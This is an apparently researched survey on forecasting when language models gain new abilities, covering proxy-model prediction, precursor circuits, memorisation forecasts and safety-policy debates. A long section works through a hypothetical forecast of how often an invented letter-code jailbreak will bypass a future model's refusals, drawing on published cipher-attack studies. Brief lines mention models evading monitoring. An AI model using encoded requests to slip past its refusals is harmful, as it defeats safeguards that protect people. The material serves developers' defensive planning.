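In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) kept the same task but changed how they measured performance on it. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter model was noisy and tended to fall as the model trained on more text, while larger models improved steadily. So they had a frontier model write out solutions and measured how well the small model predicted each token, giving more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about. With this weighting, phrases such as "the final answer is" count for little compared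 with the steps of the argument.

On six reasoning benchmarks, this measure tracked the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters better than any alternative Koh and colleagues tried. Its average error on held-out points was about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy after fine-tuning, which Snell and colleagues' method uses as input, was among the worst predictors. That comparison isn't quite fair to the method, because Koh and colleagues used the fine-tuned scores directly and did not fit a formula for the onset of the skill.

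The errors are small partly because the researchers already had the large models. They needed a large model's scores from different points in its training to learn how the small model's measure relates to the large model's accuracy. The relationship carried over to a second set of training data, where they used a small model to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter one. This could save a developer a lot of money when choosing between datasets. It helps less with the first model of a new size, or with a skill that no frontier model has, because then there is no model to write the solutions.

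### Signs inside the network

If researchers know which internal parts a skill requires, they can watch for those parts. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Gunner Howe, 2026) did this for induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Anna Lee" appears in a text and "Anna" appears again later, a model with this ability will predict "Lee". To develop induction, a model first needs a previous-token head, an attention head that tracks which token came just before each one.

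Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Models that formed this head sooner also acquired induction sooner, in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head typically appeared 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. For a frontier model, a warning that far ahead, as a share of the run, would leave time to prepare a safeguard.

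A part can also form for reasons unrelated to the skill. Howe designed an artificial language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, then trained ten models that were unable to acquire induction. All ten formed the head, so the simple rule gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule that required several parts of the mechanism gave none. Howe limits the claim to small models and skills with known precursors. Nobody has published a list of precursors for reading an invented cipher, though induction would plausibly be one.

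This method forecasts a single training run, so it can account for random variation between seeds. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some seeds of the smallest Pythia models never learned a simple repetition task, while all ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

### Which texts will a larger model memorise?

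The clearest direct test on a safety-relevant behaviour concerns memorisation. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains someone's medical or contact details. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict which passages a large model would memorise.

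The study used the Pythia models, which all saw the same text in the same order. It gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. It then used each smaller or partly trained model to forecast what the fully trained model with 12 billion parameters would memorise. Precision is the share of passages memorised by the forecasting model that the 12-billion-parameter model also memorised. Recall is the share of passages memorised by the 12-billion-parameter model that the forecasting model had already memorised. The compute column is calculated from model size and the amount of training.

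| Source of the forecast | Share of the full compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion, partly trained | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12 billion, partly trained | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
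| 12 billion, partly trained | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model has memorised a passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but the developer learns much less if the small model hasn't. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had not memorised 45% of the passages that the large model memorised. Biderman and colleagues consider these misses worse than false alarms, because a false alarm wastes only a cheap model, while a miss means training an expensive model that leaks private data. They recommend against using small models to predict what a large one will memorise.

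If the 1.4-billion-parameter model has not memorised a passage, that is useful evidence, but far from an assurance, that the large model will not memorise it either. Suppose the large model memorises 1% of all passages. Among the passages that the smaller model did not memorise, the large model memorises about 0.45%, so the risk for any one of them is roughly half as high.

Checking the large model partway through its own training worked no better. At 58% of the full compute, the partly trained model had a recall of 71.1%, compared with 79.5% for the fully trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. The figures for partial training cover only the passages the model had seen by the first checkpoint. An earlier draft reported substantially higher recall for partly trained models because of an error in the analysis code, so older summaries of this work may be too optimistic.

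Recall also did not follow a trend that was easy to extrapolate. With less than about 1% of the full compute, larger models gave better forecasts for the same amount of compute. Above about 10%, the smallest model that used the whole compute budget gave the best forecasts. Biderman and colleagues describe some of the memorisation in large models as emergent, because nothing in the smaller models' behaviour predicted it.

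The strict definition may have made the forecasts look worse, because a model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right counts as not having memorised the passage. The researchers also recorded the share of tokens each model got right. A forecaster could try to fit a trend to this share for each passage, much as Hu and colleagues did for each question.

In June 2026, *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, still listed this problem among the field's unsolved questions. The paper suggests that memorisation depends on how much spare capacity a model has, how well it already handles language, and what other text competes for the same capacity. All three change with scale, which may be why small models are a poor guide to larger ones.

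Researchers have had more success predicting memorisation in fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that learns from one fine-tuning run which kinds of text a model memorises. It can then identify passages in new data that are at risk of being memorised, before the model trains on them, and it works across subjects, model families and model sizes. Removing the flagged passages cut memorisation substantially with almost no loss of usefulness. Biderman and colleagues had looked only at whether models trained with less compute memorised a passage, and had suggested that the passage's content might help. The new result supports that suggestion, although it concerns fine-tuning, where the developer already has the base model.

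### How reliable are these forecasts?

Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that only 39% of tasks improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. This is roughly the share of tasks for which a forecaster could manage without the methods described here. It should not be read as the success rate of those methods, several of which were designed for the other 61%.

Their comparison of two research groups also shows how a flat trend can mislead. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one group's models showed no improvement as loss fell. The improvement was visible in the other group's models, which covered a wider range of losses. They describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better techniques might change.

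In a 2026 follow-up, Lourie and colleagues found that small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. With randomly chosen settings, 7.9% of their 4-million-parameter models came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A small model may therefore seem to lack a skill because its developer chose poor settings. The study measured only loss, so it is still unclear whether careful tuning would also make performance on tasks more predictable.

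The forecasting methods have had little testing. Their inventors usually tried them on four to eight tasks, after the larger models' results were already known. Predictions were recorded first only for GPT-4's coding score, the later check by Ruan and colleagues, and Howe's experiments. Nobody has measured how often forecasts from weak models come true across a random sample of skills, which is the figure a developer would most like to have.

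None of these papers tests its method on jailbreaks or refusals. Snell, Hu, OpenAI, Ruan and Koh all forecast ordinary benchmarks, Howe forecasts a basic skill in small models, and the memorisation studies involve no attempt to get past a refusal. Fine-tuning would be particularly awkward for refusals, since training a model on examples of compliance removes the refusals that the developer wants to measure. Fine-tuning could still show how close a model is to being able to read a code.

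The closest existing work is the safetywashing study by Ren and colleagues and the capability-gap curve by Panfilov and colleagues, which both use benchmark scores much as Ruan and colleagues do. The early Llama models did not fit Panfilov's curve, which shows a weakness of this approach, since a forecaster could not have learned about their safety training from any benchmark score.

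## How would a developer forecast an encoding attack on the next model?

Suppose a developer has trained four models with the same recipe, each using four times the compute of the one before, and is planning a fifth. The developer wants to know how often an attack written in a newly invented letter code will work on it. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this kind, so the numbers in this example are made up. The forecast has three parts, for understanding, compliance and usefulness.

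### Step one: can the model read the code?

This step needs no harmful text. The developer encodes a few hundred 200-character weather reports, teaches every model the code with the same lesson, and asks each model to decode the reports into plain English. The table shows the share of characters each model gets wrong for codes at three levels of difficulty. The developer sets the fourth model's results aside until the end of the step.

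| Model | Compute (first model = 1) | 8 letters changed | 16 letters changed | 26 letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9% | 30% | 93% |
| Second | 4 | 3% | 16% | 93% |
| Third | 16 | 1% | 8.5% | 92% |
| Fourth (held out) | 64 | 0.4% | 5% | 90% |

Every model can more or less read the easiest code. On the hardest code, the models' output scores barely higher than unrelated English would, so a developer has no trend to extrapolate. Fine-tuning the weaker models on harmless text in that code might show how close models are to being able to read it, which the scores alone don't show.

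The developer can forecast the error rate only for the middle code. A straight line fitted to the first three models on logarithmic axes predicts an error rate of 4.5% for the fourth, close to the measured 5%. The developer then refits the line to all four models and extends it to the fifth, which will have 256 times the compute of the first. The forecast error rate is 2.7%, with a 95% prediction interval of 2.0% to 3.5%.

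Next the developer must decide how many errors a message can contain and still be usable. Requiring none would be too strict, because attackers can repair small mistakes. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a second model to correct spelling errors in the decoded answers. Suppose a 200-character message is usable if the model makes at most five errors in it. If errors were independent, 6% of the fourth model's messages would be usable. Suppose the actual figure is 15%, because the errors cluster. To allow for this clustering, the last column below uses a negative binomial distribution fitted to that 15%.

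| Error rate of the fifth model | Messages understood, independent errors | Messages understood, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 79% | 76% |
| 2.7% | 55% | 56% |
| 3.5% | 30% | 37% |

The range for understanding is wide, even though the range of error rates is fairly narrow, because the fifth model falls on the steep part of the curve. The developer can use the same line to estimate how much compute a model needs to understand half of all messages. The central estimate is about 200 times the first model's compute, with a range of about 100 to 380 times. The fifth model, at 256 times, will probably understand more than half.

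### Step two: does it refuse what it understands?

The developer now encodes 400 harmful requests from a standard test set and gives them to the fourth model. It understands 60 of them, helping with 18 and refusing 42. Its compliance rate on the requests it understood is therefore 30%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 43%. Dividing by all 400 requests would give 4.5%, which is lower mostly because the model didn't understand the other 340.

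Some of the 42 refusals may be reactions to strange-looking text rather than to harmful content. The developer can check by sending harmless requests in the same encoding. If the model refuses those too, it may not have understood either kind of request.

The developer can learn almost nothing about refusals from the third model, because it understands only about 2% of the messages, or eight of the 400 requests. If it complied with two of those eight, its true compliance rate on messages it understands could be anywhere from 7% to 59%. The developer can't start measuring a trend in refusals until models can read the code, and by then there is only one model to measure.

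A developer might use an easier code to forecast how the fifth model will respond to the 16-letter code, since the fourth model already reads the 8-letter code almost perfectly. Suppose the fourth model complies with only 5% of harmful requests in the 8-letter code. The fifth model's compliance in the 16-letter code should also fall if harder codes work by overloading the model, but it could stay at 30% if the safety training just doesn't generalize to that code. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

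### Step three: combining the factors

For usefulness, the developer puts ordinary exam questions in the code. The fourth model keeps 60% of its normal accuracy, and the trend across models suggests 70% for the fifth, give or take ten points. The central forecast is then

$$0.56 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 \approx 0.12$$

If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the forecast success rate is roughly 7% to 20% per try. The fourth model's rate is 2.7%, so the developer should expect the attack to work about four times as often on the next model. An attacker with ten tries per request could succeed on 71% of requests, but only if the tries are independent and each has the same chance of success.

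These forecasts assume that the safety training stays the same. The next table keeps the forecasts for understanding and usefulness and changes only the one for compliance.

| Safety training of the fifth model | Compliance | Attack success per try |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the fourth model's | 30% | 12% |
| Extended to cover invented codes | 2% | 0.8% |
| Weakened by new training to follow instructions | 60% | 24% |

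Compliance is by far the weakest step in the forecast. The developer's own choices change the forecast by a factor of thirty, compared with a factor of two for uncertainty about whether the next model can read the code. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differed in compliance by about as much on well-known codes that both could read.

The developer can therefore only forecast that, if the safety training stays the same, this attack will probably work on 7% to 20% of tries. The forecast is still useful because it shows that the current training will not be enough. But it is hard to check, because a developer who trusts the forecast will extend the safety training, which will make the attack fail. To test the forecast, the developer would have to give the old safety training to a copy of the new model, or else score only the forecast of reading skill.

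An attacker can also choose a different code. The fifth model may be able to use the 26-letter code, and the first four models provide almost no evidence about that code. The 12% is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess if the attacker adapts.

### How well did past predictions do?

Researchers have been making predictions about ciphers since 2023, but without dates or probabilities, so they can only be scored loosely.

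Yuan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ciphers absent from the pretraining data cannot work. About a year later, Huang and colleagues disproved this as a general claim by getting random codes to work on five commercial models. A forecaster in 2023 already had good reasons to doubt it. GPT-4 could use a Caesar cipher that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, so a cipher skill could go from absent to nearly complete between one model and the next. Researchers also knew that larger models learn more from examples in a prompt. This evidence better supported the conclusion that invented ciphers did not work yet. It could not have shown when they would start to work, however, and the scoring counted whole answers as valid or not, so it could not have shown partial progress on them.

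Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt made a better forecast that same summer when they suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13. They were right about the skill, since GPT-5 could decode most such requests. But it refused or otherwise failed to help with every one of them, so the skill did not lead to the vulnerability they were worried about.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues wrote that attackers can devise "bijections that current models cannot learn, but future models can". They based this prediction on the flat stretches of their plot, where the codes were too hard for any model to do the exam. Evidence from 2026 indirectly supports it. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models decode ciphers that defeat weaker ones. Rivasseau reports that recent models from three companies can learn unfamiliar ciphers from a prompt, though how far their safety training fails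 varies widely. A more direct test would be to try newer models on the four- and five-digit codes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not use in 2024. The prediction was fairly safe, because if one model cannot learn a code, a later one still might.

Huang and colleagues added, more cautiously, that the attacks might grow even stronger with scale. The record on that prediction is mixed, because Anthropic's safeguard classifiers now stop most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected. At the end of 2024, a forecaster could have used the published exam scores in code to make roughly the first step of the worked forecast, but could not have known how much Anthropic and OpenAI would spend on safeguards over the next two years.

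The 2024 and 2026 results also differ on timing. The skill appeared in 2024 with Huang and colleagues' teaching method and about two years later with Rivasseau's. A developer should therefore test with the most thorough lesson an attacker could plausibly give, and use the same lesson for every model in the series.

### What do rules and company policies require?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the closest thing to a legal duty to forecast. Published in July 2025, it is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories divide each severe risk into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.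 They also commit to lighter tests during development, at trigger points they may define by time, training compute or stage of development.

The tiers are defined mainly by capability. A company could therefore meet this duty by forecasting when a model will be able to give serious help with a biological weapon, without forecasting whether a cipher will bypass the model's safeguards against giving that help.

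The main developers' own frameworks began with regular testing rather than forecasts. The intervals were in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute:

- OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled.
- Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.
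- Anthropic's version of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of other improvements. It also asked for informal forecasts of whether test results would improve before the next round.

All three companies have since revised these documents, so the intervals show their first approach, not their current requirements. The interval matters a great deal for a skill that develops quickly. In the invented series, a developer who tested after every doubling would see the share of messages understood go from 15% to 35% to 56%. A developer who tested after every sixfold increase could skip the fifth model, because it has only four times the compute of the fourth. The tests in the companies' documents were for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could run all of them on schedule without ever trying a cipher.

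### The dispute over perplexity

A public argument began in November 2026 over which number should trigger precautions. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed on OpenAI's behalf that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Under the plan, as described in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and had better monitoring tools. They would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, repeated the call for limits on 30 November, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

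The published losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measured them on held-out text from its own codebase. Mowshowitz is concerned that GPT-4o and later models split text into tokens differently from earlier ones, which could distort the comparison, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate to use alongside other measures, mainly for comparing models within the same family.

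Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

- Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
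- Developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so their positions are closer than they appear in the headlines. They differ mostly over how much to rely on loss.

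In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss, using reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that result carried over to the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

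Kaplan's second drawback hardly matters to a developer making a private forecast, who has no limit to evade and nothing to gain from a misleading score. The first matters as much as it does for a limit. The third matters for predicting compliance, because more reinforcement learning could make a model more or less willing to help with an encoded request, and loss would not reflect either change.

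### Could one number warn of a specific weakness?

The developer could put loss instead of compute on the horizontal axis of the worked forecast, and the first step might work as well or better. But the developer would still have to test models in the 16-letter code to learn at what loss the models can read it. A score measured on OpenAI's codebase has no particular connection to letter codes. An index of many benchmarks has the same problem, although it does include the gains from reinforcement learning.

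A narrower version of Pachocki's measure would be more useful. The developer could give each model the lesson and then measure its loss on harmless text written in the code. This takes little compute and doesn't depend on a threshold for success, so it could reveal progress on the 26-letter code that the error rates are too coarse to show. The developer would need a separate measurement for each family of codes, and the loss still wouldn't measure refusals.

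A developer can use a general measure to tell when old test results are out of date. This would have been useful recently, because progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fall in OpenAI's loss sped up by even more in early 2026. If a model could read a particular code once loss fell by another 0.05, a forecaster using the old rate would have expected that to take more than two years, but at the rate Cotra and Denain estimate for 2026, it would take less than four months.
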